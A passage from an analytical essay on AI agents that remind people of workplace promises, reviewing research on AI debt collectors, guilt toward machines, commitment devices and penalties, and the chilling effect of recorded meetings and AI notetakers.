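The AI calls also seem to have done lasting harm. Borrowers who started with an AI caller were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Borrowers first called by a person at a weekend, or by an inexperienced caller, also paid less at first but caught up within days. But their initial shortfall was only 1 or 2 points, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done as much harm.

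These AI callers date from 2021 and 2022 and were far cruder than today's language models. The lender upgraded them five times during the study. The largest improvement, over several versions, raised the amount they had collected by day 5 by 3 points, but they still collected much less than human callers did. A modern system could hold a much better conversation, but that might not get borrowers to keep their promises if those in the study were reacting to knowing the caller was a machine rather than to its clumsiness.

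Some evidence suggests that simply knowing the caller is a machine matters. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human salespeople. When the AI callers disclosed at the start that they were machines, their success rate fell by about 80 per cent. Accepting an attractive loan is very different from paying an overdue bill, but Maya would always know that her assistant was software, so better conversation might close only part of the gap.

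### Following rules and behaving badly in front of a machine

People don't disregard an instruction just because a machine chose it. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

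About half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others learned that another user of the recruitment site had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3 per cent followed it, and 63.9 per cent did in the other. The coin task involved no promise, and nobody was going to ask the participants what they had done, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the debt results. In similar experiments, a little over half of people follow such rules, largely regardless of who sets them. So the study probably shows more about people's respect for rules than about the authority of ChatGPT.

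Suri and colleagues also measured how close people felt to whoever had set the rule. On an 11-point scale, the average was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for another user. The researchers asked people what they would do if various shares of others followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it, and those who felt closer to the rule-setter were more willing to follow it. Closeness made no significant difference in the coin task itself, so the study offers at most weak evidence that people would comply more with a friendlier agent.

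Misconduct is a closer comparison to breaking a promise. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that consumers were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI agents and robots than towards people, because they expected to feel less guilt afterwards. The effect didn't seem to come from a belief that machines were worse at catching them. It was smaller when the machine had humanlike features, which fits the idea that people need to see something as at least slightly like a person before they mind wronging it.

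Loss of face may also matter. *Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior*, by Rohden and Espartel, reports an experiment in which people considered an online request for compensation. Dealing with an AI reduced the moral scrutiny they felt and led to more unethical behaviour. Someone who has broken a promise often dreads the awkward conversation at least as much as the guilt, and with an AI agent they can largely avoid that conversation.

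This could affect how accurate an agent's records are, as well as whether people keep their promises. Suppose the agent asks Maya at noon whether she has sent the figures, and she hasn't. If Tom had asked, she would probably have apologised. With the agent, she may be more tempted to click "done" and finish them after lunch. These experiments didn't study reminders, but an agent that accepts people's answers without checking them may get more false ones than a colleague would.

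### Confronting people with their own words

An agent can also try to make people uncomfortable about not meeting their own standards. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot named Emily to make meetings more inclusive. After a meeting, Emily collected feedback from the participants. Before the next one, it shared the feedback anonymously and asked each person to adopt a goal, such as letting others speak more. It then asked them to recall a time when they had fallen short of that goal. Psychologists call this technique induced hypocrisy.

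In the laboratory, 28 people who already knew each other met in seven groups. Each group held one meeting without this conversation and then one with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated Emily's influence on how they took part at a median of 0.13 in the first meeting and 0.75 in the second.

Measured behaviour changed less. Speaking time was somewhat more balanced in the second meeting, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11 when the researchers compared groups). In the abstract, they nevertheless state that the agent made speaking times more balanced. The agent may have had a modest effect that seven groups were too few to detect. But the ordinary meeting always came first, so some of the change could have come from practice. People can sincerely believe that an agent influenced them even if a recording shows little difference in their behaviour.

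In a field study with ten employees of a consulting firm, the effect on self-reported influence was smaller and not statistically significant. The employees were busy and often rushed through the conversation. One told Emily that the goal was to "get things done". Emily suggested aiming for more balanced participation instead. The employee agreed and later reported being more mindful of it during the meeting. Another valued that Emily refused to accept a shallow answer, because a form couldn't have done that.

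An agent that quotes Maya's promise back to her would work in a similar way. But Emily could only propose goals, which users had to adopt willingly, whereas Maya told Tom she would send the figures, so a reminder of her own words may make her feel guilty. If the agent confronts her about lunch, which she never really committed to, she has no inconsistency to feel guilty about and will probably just be annoyed.

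### When a person is waiting and a machine follows up

The findings mostly fit together if a machine counts as an audience, but a weaker one than a person. People felt more accountable to Leon than to a questionnaire, and borrowers took promises to an AI caller less seriously than promises to a human one. The coin experiment is compatible with both results because it gave participants no audience. But none of these studies compared having no audience with having a machine or a person as the audience in the same situation, so the ranking combines results about career goals that people chose for themselves with results about debts that many would rather not have paid.

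An agent's effect may also depend on whether someone has forgotten a promise or doesn't want to keep it. Among small debts, the long-run gap between AI and human callers was only about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores, and larger for the others. Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers with good scores mainly needed a reminder, which a machine can give, while the others needed persuading. But in the randomised experiment, borrowers with good scores showed the largest lasting loss after starting with an AI caller, which complicates this account. Even so, an agent is probably more useful if Maya has lost track of the time than if she has decided that Tom's figures aren't worth the trouble.

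Maya also made her promise to Tom, not to the agent. Vanberg's results suggest that this alone gives her a reason to keep it, whatever she thinks of software. The agent only has to remind her of what she owes Tom, without making her feel that she owes the agent anything.

The debt study is a reason for caution, since the borrowers also owed their money to someone other than the caller. But the AI caller was the only one to hear the borrower's promise, whereas Tom heard Maya's himself. The creditor was also a large company, so a human caller may have been the only person the borrower could feel bad about letting down. Maya can feel bad about letting Tom down even if a machine reminds her. A machine's disadvantage should therefore be smaller in her case, though these studies don't show by how much.

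The wording of the reminder may help. The agent should mention the person who is waiting if people keep promises out of guilt, and what they promised if they care about keeping their word. Telling Maya "You told Tom he'd have the figures by noon, and his meeting is at one" does both. But the reminder has to be true. If Tom has already found the figures elsewhere, the agent is making Maya feel guilty about letting him down when he no longer needs anything from her.

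But if Tom stops following up because the agent does it for him, Maya faces only software when she is late, and the experiments on guilt suggest that she will find this easier than facing Tom. The agent could pass her answers on to him, which would give her a human audience again, but the private reminder would then also be a report to Tom. The agent should at least tell her who will read her answer before she writes it.

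Sending an agent might also make Maya less willing to help Tom later. Choi and colleagues imagine a department chair who sends an AI to ask a colleague to join a tedious committee. The colleague may refuse, and may also be less willing to help when the chair next asks in person. Their evidence is that borrowers missed later payments. Those borrowers had received several calls a day and warnings about their credit, so one polite reminder about budget figures should do much less damage. But if Maya hears from Tom's agent every week and never from Tom, she may reasonably conclude that he doesn't care enough to ask her himself.

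Some of the consultants in the field study had similar doubts about letting Emily speak for their colleagues. Anonymous feedback was hard to judge because people couldn't tell whether the sender knew the subject. Several wanted to raise problems with colleagues directly. A manager worried that people would word their criticism less carefully if it was anonymous. Junior staff saw more of an advantage, since an agent could spare them a confrontation with their boss. Tom might likewise be glad to have software remind Maya if she were his manager.

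Another option is to have a person take the promises and use AI only to assist. Huang and Schmacker (2024), in *Can AI help people assess the trustworthiness of promises?*, registered a trial with a debt collection agency in the Philippines, planned for 900 to 1,000 collectors. An AI model warns some collectors when a debtor will probably break a promise made to them, and the collector can then call the debtor to negotiate a new arrangement. The registration contains no results, so it is unclear whether the warnings help.

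The same division of work would suit Maya and Tom. Shortly after noon, the agent could tell Tom privately that it hasn't seen the figures and let him decide whether to ask Maya for them. A message from Tom would probably matter more to Maya than one from the agent, and he could decide he can manage without the figures.

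## Penalties people choose for themselves and penalties imposed on them

Maya can ignore a reminder from Tom or the agent without penalty. If reminders don't get her out running in the morning, she can set a penalty herself, for instance by giving a friend $50 that she gets back only if she runs ten times this month. This is a commitment device, an arrangement a person enters in advance that penalizes them for departing from their own plan. Maya chooses it before she is tempted, it binds only her, and she knows exactly what she will lose if she fails.

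An agent that fined her for missing a casual promise would have none of these features unless she had agreed to the fine. Its makers might still argue that it helps her in the same way as the friend with the $50, by getting her to do what she said she would. Whether they are right depends partly on why commitment devices work.

### Why anyone would agree to a penalty

Economists usually explain commitment devices by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a task costs Maya 6 today and brings her 10 tomorrow, and that she counts anything after today at half its value. Yesterday the cost and the benefit both lay in the future, so the task seemed worth half of 10 − 6, or 2, and she planned to do it. Today the cost counts in full:

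10/2 − 6 = −1

The task now looks like a loss, so she puts it off, although nothing about it has changed.

Now suppose she will owe a penalty P tomorrow if she skips the task. The penalty also counts half today, so skipping feels like a loss of P/2. She will do the task if P/2 is greater than 1, so any penalty above 2 is enough. If she had to pay immediately, any penalty above 1 would be enough. Either way she never pays, because the threat gets her to do the task.

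Penalties can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose Maya loses the files she needs, and the cost of the task unexpectedly rises to 12. The task is no longer worth doing, and without a penalty she would drop it. With a penalty of 20, doing it feels like a loss of 7 and skipping it like a loss of 10, so she does it and loses 2 overall, spending 12 to gain 10. With a penalty of 3, she would skip the task but lose 3. Only an exemption for unexpected trouble would spare her both losses, and an agent that reads a team channel may never learn about the missing files.

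Maya can also misjudge herself. If she expects to count tomorrow at 55 per cent of its value, she will calculate that a penalty of 1 is enough. But if she counts it at only half when the day comes, doing the task feels like a loss of 1 and paying the penalty like a loss of 0.5. She skips the task and pays, which leaves her worse off than if she had never signed up. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) models this mistake and looks for it among savers in the Philippines.

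### What happened when people could choose

John's field experiment was one of three that rural banks ran in the southern Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 bank customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the main reason to choose it was the lock.

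In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had bank staff approach smokers in the street and offer them an account to pay into for six months. The bank returned the money of those who then passed a urine test for nicotine and gave everyone else's to charity. John's savers agreed to make fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and chose their own fee, above a minimum, for falling three deposits behind. This fee also went to charity.

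| Contract | Accepted the offer | Effect of making the offer | Among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings | 28% | Savings rose by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group after a year | Half never added to their first deposit |
| Deposits for quitting smoking | 11% | Smokers were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test after a year | 66% failed the six-month test and lost their money |
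| Savings with a self-chosen fee | 27% | Savings rose by 429 pesos (about $10) more than in the control group by the date of the savings goal | 55% fell behind and owed the fee |

The effects in the third column are averages over everybody who got an offer, including the majority who turned it down, so the effects on those who accepted were larger. Only 9 to 15 per cent of smokers in the control group passed the surprise test, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. The gain in locked savings was about 80 per cent of customers' previous balances.

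The lock may not fully explain that. Another group of customers got a visit encouraging them to save but no locked account, and the average difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. However, customers offered the lock were more likely to have increased their savings at all. Most of the smokers could also have someone from the bank come every week to collect deposits, so some may have quit partly because they had to face that person.

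The last column is less encouraging. Most of John's savers who took the contract lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck doesn't explain this well. Of the 63 who fell behind, 35 stopped right after their opening deposit, and the reported illnesses and other emergencies were too rare and too spread out to account for that. Eighty per cent had chosen the lowest fee the bank allowed. John concludes that many of them underestimated how large a penalty they needed, much as Maya did when she chose 1.

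John didn't assign the fees at random, though, so the experiment can't show that a higher fee would have made these people save. Some people who failed may still have benefited from trying. Several smokers who failed the test told Giné and colleagues that they had spent less on cigarettes. The contract suited some people, since two thirds of John's successful savers signed up for a second round. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and found no design that suits everyone.

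Both savings accounts had exemptions for events such as a medical emergency or a death in the family, but no customer used one in the first six months. In John's survey, 45 per cent of people reported at least one emergency over a similar period. Many of these emergencies wouldn't have qualified, but some people who did qualify may not have known about the exemption or may not have wanted to ask. An agent that fines people unless they send an excuse would probably fine some people who had a valid excuse.

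### Software that holds people to a plan

Software can track a person's plans much more closely than a bank can, and people have used it for years to limit their own screen time. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) review these tools in *SwitchTube* and note that strict ones cut screen time more, but people get frustrated and abandon them. Users of one tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult settings and gradually move to easier ones, though they still hoped to go back.

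Lukoff and colleagues then tested a commitment that was easy to undo. For three weeks, 46 people watched YouTube through an app with two modes, one that opened with recommended videos and one that opened with a search box. When they could switch at will, they felt more in control and more satisfied, and said their viewing fitted their goals better. This suggests that a commitment can help even if a person can get out of it, although the study relied heavily on how people felt about the app.

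The closest recent trial of an AI that holds people to a stated plan used no penalties. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Intent Assistant. The user types an intention such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to clarify it. The model then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a notification if the user seems to be off task. Over three weeks, 22 people tried the assistant, a simple reminder app and a version that only kept a log. They were off task for about 10 per cent of the time with the assistant and 17 per cent with the reminder.

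A language model made those estimates, so they aren't fully independent of the technology under test, but the users also said they felt more absorbed in their work. In earlier interviews, computer users had preferred notifications they could dismiss to being blocked by software.

On a separate set of test recordings, the assistant was about 88 per cent accurate at judging whether somebody was on task. A user can dismiss a mistaken notification in a second, but would have to dispute a mistaken fine. The trial is good evidence for gentle monitoring of goals that people have just typed in themselves, but it gives no reason to think that the assistant would work better if it fined users.

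### Whether a fine only helps people do what they said

The argument that a fine merely helps Maya do what she said she wanted assumes that her remark states a goal she has thought about, that she wants somebody to hold her to it, and that she would accept the penalty. Any one of these assumptions can be false when the promise is casual.

Maya hadn't thought much about lunch with Tom when she mentioned it, but even people who take much more care may not have settled on a goal. The first deposit at John's bank was due a week after customers signed the contract, and 45 of the 159 who signed never paid it. All 159 had written a savings plan with an adviser and filled in a good deal of paperwork. If more than a quarter of them dropped out within a week, a sentence typed in a team channel is weak evidence of what somebody wants.

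Present bias also fails to justify a penalty for Maya's promise of the budget figures, but for a different reason. She may have thought carefully about the promise, but the figures aren't her goal. Tom needs them, and she may find them tedious to prepare. The present-bias argument relies on the penalty benefiting the person who pays it, and here most of the benefit goes to Tom. Anyone who wants to fine Maya has to argue from what she owes him, which is a respectable argument but isn't about helping her. Tom can rightly demand the figures, but he doesn't obviously have a right to take her money when they are late.

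The smoking experiment shows that people can state an intention without wanting to be held to it. Before the bank made its offer, 54 per cent of the smokers who would receive it said they would quit within six months. Only 11 per cent signed the contract, and going by the published averages, the rate was only about 15 per cent among those who had said they would quit. Some who declined may have distrusted the bank or had no money to spare. But "I'll quit within six months" is the kind of sentence an agent would extract as a commitment, and most people who said something like it turned down a penalty for failing.

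Some people may accept a penalty to impress others. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (Exley and Naecker, 2017) found that people want commitment devices more when others are watching. If an agent asks Maya in front of twelve colleagues whether it should hold her to her word, she may say yes mainly to avoid looking unreliable.

People who want a penalty usually want a small one. Eighty per cent of John's savers picked the lowest fee, and 90 per cent of the smokers who signed opened their accounts with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, though most added more later. This makes it hard for an agent to set a fine. One that people would willingly accept may be too small to change what they do, or may even backfire by making them feel they have paid to be late. A larger one may be more than they agreed to risk.

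John cites an exception, an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target. Workers chose it 36 per cent of the time and then met the target 97 per cent of the time. But they set their own targets, and did so cautiously, whereas Maya had no such penalty in mind when she spoke about lunch.

Reporting Maya to her manager fails this requirement even more clearly. She can decide whether to risk $50, but she can't know how her manager will judge a missed deadline, or whether it will come up at her next pay review.

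### When a chatbot helps people think a goal through

An agent could try to meet these objections by discussing a remark with the speaker before holding her to it. The resulting goal would be more considered, and she could say whether she still wanted it. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues tested something close to this in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026). Schimpf also led the trial of the AI career coach Leon.

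The new study had 543 people in Britain use one of five chatbots to set a personal goal and plan how to act on it. The simplest chatbot worked like a form, with two fixed messages and no help. The most elaborate one led people through the process step by step, suggested examples and questioned vague answers. Its users wrote far better plans and much more specific goals, which scored 3.62 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.15 for the form.

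They were also less committed to those goals, averaging 3.96 on a five-point scale with the most elaborate chatbot, compared with 4.22 with the form. Their stated intention to act fell from 5.87 to 5.22 on a longer scale. The paper is inconsistent about whether the drop in commitment was statistically significant, giving p = 0.127 in the main text and p = 0.005 in an appendix. The averages fit the appendix better, because they differ by 0.26, which is close to the appendix's estimate of 0.24 and well above the main text's 0.10.

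Schimpf and colleagues suggest two main explanations. The chatbot may have made people feel that the goal was no longer quite their own, or it may have made them see how much work reaching it would take. Either would weaken the argument that a fine merely helps people do what they wanted. If people lost their sense of ownership, an agent that turns "I'll try to look at your draft" into a task with a deadline may make Maya want to do it less. If they only then saw how much work was involved, an agent that enforced their first statement would be holding them to a plan they hadn't thought through.

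The second explanation is also rather hopeful, because people may be better off dropping a goal that doesn't suit them before they stake anything on it. But the researchers measured commitment immediately after the chat and didn't check whether people later pursued their goals. More specific goals might still have led to more progress, even if people were a little less enthusiastic about them. Participants were also free to choose any goal, and nobody else was waiting for the result.

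### Agreeing once to be held to everything

Someone who wants agents to impose fines can reply that people needn't agree to each one. Maya could consent once by choosing a setting labeled "Hold me to whatever I promise in this channel, at $5 a time." She would then have chosen the penalty and known its size in advance. Forgetting later that a remark counted would be much like forgetting any other rule she had accepted.

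This reply is serious because some commitment devices do work this way. Customers who opened a locked savings account agreed once to a lock that covered every later deposit. But they knew with each deposit that the bank would lock up the money. Maya isn't thinking about fines when she mentions lunch, and she can't tell which of her remarks the software will store. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 19 remarks a week, so if nobody acted on those remarks, the team could owe $95 a week for breaking promises no one had made.

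General consent also requires more foresight than a savings plan does. John's savers had one goal, a fixed schedule and only a few months to plan for, and most still misjudged what they would do. Maya would have to predict how she would behave after every promise she might make, including ones she can't yet imagine.

She should also be able to change her mind. A commitment device would be useless against present bias if she could switch it off each time she felt like skipping a task, but an agreement that covers everything she says and never ends is much harder to defend than a six-month contract about cigarettes. A reasonable compromise would let her leave at any time but still hold her to the promises she had already made.

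It also matters who suggests the setting. *Promises on the go* (2023) cites a study by Belot and colleagues of the television game show *Golden Balls*, in which contestants cooperated more after volunteering a commitment than after being prompted for one. This could mean that volunteering binds people more strongly, or only that trustworthy people volunteer. The paper also cites a study in which people who promised to pay their taxes on time had already been more punctual than those who didn't promise. Either way, an agent that gets everyone to say "I commit" shouldn't expect them all to be as reliable as people who say it unprompted.

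The paper's experiments show that freely given promises can work well without any penalty. Outside a German university cafeteria, students could take €1 with no conditions, or €4 if they promised to return €2 on their way out. In a comparison group, students who took the €4 could return as much or as little as they liked. Returns were anonymous, so nobody could find out who had kept the money. Of those who promised, 63 per cent returned at least €2, compared with 22 per cent of those who took the €4 without a promise.

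In a second experiment, students received €3 and a stamp for posting a card within a week. Of those whose form included the word "promise", 54 per cent posted it on time, compared with 52 per cent of those who agreed without using the word. This fits the view that plain statements such as Maya's can bind people. But every student had agreed to post the card, so the experiment can't show how much the agreement itself mattered.

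These promises were not entirely spontaneous either, since students had to make one to get the larger sum, but they could easily take the €1 and walk away. An employee whose manager recommends a new setting may not feel able to refuse, and her consent is then closer to an elicited commitment than to a voluntary one. By the paper's reasoning, if she had no real choice, she has every right to go back on it.

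General consent works better if Maya also has to mark each promise she wants it to cover. She could agree to the $5 penalty once, then write "hold me to this" after her message about the budget figures but not after her remarks about the draft or lunch. The terms should also cover what happens if Tom tells her not to bother. If he does, she no longer owes him the figures, but that doesn't automatically cancel a stake she has placed with someone else. Unless she has asked for something stricter, the agent should return her $5, because she has no reason to pay for not sending figures Tom no longer wants.

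## What people stop saying when promises are recorded

The surest way for Maya to avoid a penalty for broken promises is to stop making promises. The agent's records would then look excellent, but Tom would get less help. Nobody would notice the loss, because there would be no record of the offers Maya decided not to make.

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful or harmless speech because they fear the consequences. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, traced it to fear of punishment combined with uncertainty about the legal process. Courts make mistakes, so a newspaper may drop a true story that it can't be sure of proving at trial.

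Youn (2013) uses the term "chilling effect" for cases where government action indirectly deters speech. Maya's case doesn't involve the government, but Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, lists job loss and social ostracism among the things that can silence people. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, describes a broader view from the legal scholar Daniel Solove: people may hold back even when they expect no punishment, because they don't know who will later see the information or how it will be used.

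Some holding back does no harm. Schauer called a chilling effect benign when it deters only what the law may properly forbid. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes work calls in which some employees leave, the notetaker stays on, and the whole team then receives a transcript of what those who stayed said about their colleagues. If people respond by being less rude about absent colleagues, the team loses very little. Similarly, Maya is justifiably cautious if she stops promising figures she probably won't finish. It is a chilling effect if she stops offering help she would probably have given and Tom would have welcomed.

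### What people read and said after the surveillance disclosures

In the best-known measurement, Penney tested whether, after Edward Snowden's leaks, people avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. The leaked documents, which newspapers began publishing in June 2013, described mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The study followed 48 articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched terrorism-related terms on a government list for monitoring social media.

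The articles had about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19 per cent. Since a simple average can hide a longer trend, Penney also fitted one line to the earlier months and another to the later ones. The gap between the lines in June was about a third of the previous month's views. Some of that gap came from the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during fighting in Gaza in 2012 and 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

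Wikipedia's total English-language traffic also fell by 15 per cent that month, so only about 10 points of the drop were specific to these articles. Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which should worry readers less. In the model that best accounted for correlation between successive months, traffic to the sensitive articles fell by 25 per cent and traffic to the others by 7 per cent. In a simpler model, the falls were 26 and 19 per cent, though the 19 per cent fall wasn't statistically significant. The sudden drop in traffic to sensitive articles looks real, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

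The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's careful method but points out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift can't easily explain a sudden drop in June, but it could explain part of the later decline, especially as Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole did include phones. In an earlier study that Penney built on, Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 per cent.

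Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that people are less likely to state political views publicly when they think most others disagree, a pattern called the spiral of silence. Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the NSA monitors people online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would respond to it. After the reminder, people who thought their view was unpopular were less willing to express it, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified.

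The reminder didn't silence everybody, and participants only predicted what they would do about a made-up post. Neither study involved promises or colleagues. Maya has much less to fear from her manager than from a terrorism investigation, but her manager is far more likely to read what she wrote.

### How a penalty removes useful offers

A promise can be worth making even if it might be broken. Suppose Maya is thinking of offering to check Tom's slides. The offer is worth 2 to her, because she likes helping him and he often returns the favour, but there is a 20 per cent chance that other work will get in the way. If breaking her word means an awkward apology, which she counts as a loss of 3, her expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and she makes the offer. If an agent reports failures to her manager and this raises the loss to 12, her expected loss is 2.4. That is more than the offer is worth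 to her, so she doesn't make it, even though she had an 80 per cent chance of keeping her word.

If an offer is worth b to Maya and she loses c when it fails, she makes it only when the chance of failure is below b/c. If b is 2, she makes offers that fail less than two thirds of the time when c is 3, but only those that fail less than one sixth of the time when c is 12.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the offers are worth to Tom. Suppose a kept promise is worth 5 to him and a broken one −4. Maya's offer to check the slides is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 to him, and 1.4 to her if there is no agent, so together they lose 4.6 when she stays silent. An offer with a 60 per cent chance of failure would be worth 0.2 to her and −0.4 to him, a combined loss of 0.2. With these invented numbers, they are better off without an offer once its chance of failure passes about 58 per cent,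 but with the agent Maya stops offering once it passes 17 per cent.

Mistakes by the agent make this worse, much as mistakes by courts do in Schauer's account. With a penalty of 8, Maya's expected loss is 1.6, so she still offers to check the slides. If the agent also marks one in eight of her kept promises as broken, perhaps because she gave Tom her comments over the phone, her chance of a penalty rises to 30 per cent and her expected loss to 2.4, which is enough to stop her offering.

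In the model, Maya can't change the chance of failure. But if the larger penalty leads her to plan better, and the chance of failure drops to 10 per cent, the expected penalty is only 1.2 (10 per cent of 12). She will make the offer as long as she puts the burden of the extra care at less than 0.8. Enforcement is therefore likely to deter people from making promises mostly when failure is outside their control. That is a particular problem for junior employees, whose managers can give them something more urgent at any time.

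### Hedging, leaving the channel and speaking for the record

Maya could also protect herself by saying "I'll try to look at your slides", which is honest if her week is uncertain. But if everyone hedges every offer, Tom can no longer tell which ones he can plan around. And if the agent drops the word "try" when it stores her remark, hedging won't protect her, and she has more reason to stay silent.

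Someone who doesn't want an offer recorded could also make it in person, away from the recording. In a Pew survey reported in The Week's *Poll*, 86 per cent of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA programme in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it. Recording can't explain the whole difference, since a post also reaches many more people. Some people prefer to have the recording stopped. *Are You Recording This?*, an article from the consultancy Korn Ferry, mentions a company director who asked for a pause in the recording before reading a statement to the board.

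If Maya makes her offers in the corridor instead of the channel, Tom still gets her help, but the agent's records become misleading. A colleague who makes ten promises in the channel and breaks two will look less reliable than one who makes ten in person and breaks five.

People may also start saying things just to get them on the record. One executive interviewed by Barry said that workers learn to drop keywords into meetings so that they show up in the AI summary. Another contrasted "speaking for the record" with thinking out loud. These are impressions from people in the industry, but someone could plausibly do the same with a promise tracker. Maya could announce small things she was going to do anyway, such as sending round the minutes, and build an impressive record without helping anyone more than before.

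People sometimes speak openly even when they are being recorded. In the field study *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), participants told an AI diary things they wouldn't have been comfortable telling other people, including their anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative. They saw the software as non-judgmental and expected no social consequences. This suggests that people worry less about being recorded than about who will read the record, so Maya may be more guarded with her employer's assistant than with her own.

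### What is known about AI notetakers and candour

The most dramatic figure on AI notetakers comes from Fellow, a company that sells one. In its report *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025*, 84 per cent of respondents said they modify what they say when an AI notetaker is present. Fellow doesn't state how many people it surveyed. Of the respondents, 41 per cent worked in information technology and 31 per cent in operations, which Fellow describes as the departments responsible for security and compliance.

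Three quarters of Fellow's respondents used a notetaker at work. KEYT reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans, commissioned by a law firm, in which only a third said a notetaker had been present in their meetings. The questions weren't identical, but the gap suggests that Fellow's respondents were unusual.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by modifying what they say. They might have withheld a doubt about the project, or just spoken more clearly and gossiped less. Fellow interprets the answer as greater awareness. Korn Ferry's article gives the same figure without a source, in a discussion of whether recording stifles conversation. Some of this caution is surely justified, since 47 per cent of the notetaker users in Fellow's survey said a notetaker had recorded or shared something they hadn't meant it to capture.

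A second vendor, Read AI, has published a more reassuring result. *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, a report for the company by Hinds, an expert on organisational behaviour, analyses 159,870 meetings that Read AI's software captured over 60 days. After adjusting for how many of each group were present, Hinds found that managers spoke only about 3 per cent more than employees who didn't manage anyone. Women spoke about 9 per cent more than men. Earlier research had led Hinds to expect managers and men to dominate.

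But every meeting in the data had the software running, so there were no meetings without it for comparison. Hinds acknowledges that companies that buy such tools may already run more balanced meetings, and repeats the point in Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work*. Others dropped this caution when they repeated the result. Read AI announced that the technology was "eliminating" self-censoring, and Stoller wrote in Fortune that recorded meetings "lead" ordinary employees to speak nearly as much as their managers.

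Speaking time is a poor measure of candour. A junior analyst can talk for half of a meeting without disagreeing with anyone or offering to do anything. Speaking time also leaves out what people type, and the study *Virtual Voices* found that women take part more than men in the written chat of virtual meetings.

Independent research addresses the question less directly. Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann (2023), in *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools*, include psychological safety, people's sense that they can speak up without being punished for it, among the issues raised by software that analyses recorded meetings. In the laboratory study *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host told participants about problems in their meeting, including that some people hadn't felt comfortable expressing themselves. The participants mostly ignored its suggestions but still rated their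 meetings more highly, which is a reason to distrust what people say about such tools.

Surveys could also exaggerate a chilling effect. Penney notes that people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows, which is why the Wikipedia study used page views. The people in Fellow's survey may similarly be less careful than they think.

How long the software keeps a recording may affect how people feel about it. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a survey in automotive engineering, most of the 41 respondents would let software record their meetings to write the minutes if it then deleted the recording. Those who objected mostly mentioned confidential information. An agent that follows up on promises can't fully meet that condition, because it has to keep some record until the promise falls due. It could delete the conversation and keep only the promise, but then Maya couldn't show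 that she had said "I'll try".

### The case for a record

Fewer promises can be better for the people who depend on them. Suppose Tom moves a client meeting because Maya has promised him the budget figures. He gains 5 if she keeps the promise, but now loses 30 instead of 4 if she breaks it. A promise with an 80 per cent chance of success is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 to him, so he would have been better off if she had said nothing and he had made other arrangements. If the agent leads her to promise only when the chance of success is 90 per cent, her promise is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 to him.

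This is a good argument for firmer enforcement when someone's plans depend heavily on a promise, but a weaker one for slides and lunches. Tom could also get some of the same benefit by telling Maya about the client, since she would then know to promise only if she was sure.

A record can also protect people who are less likely to be believed. Suppose a manager promises Maya a week off if she works through the weekend, then denies having said it. Without a record, she will have trouble proving the promise. The granddaughter in *Ricketts v Scothorn* was in a much stronger position because her grandfather had put his promise in writing.

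Hinds argues in the Katie Couric Media article that when colleagues pass over a woman's idea and then praise a man for repeating it, a transcript makes it easier to see whose idea it was. Hinds adds that people are more likely to speak up when they know their words won't vanish. That would be the opposite of a chilling effect, and it is plausible for people who are often ignored, but the meeting data can't confirm it. Harrison and Macchiarella (2026), in *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, suggest that recording may silence junior people in strongly hierarchical cultures and encourage wider participation elsewhere, though they offer no measurements of their own.

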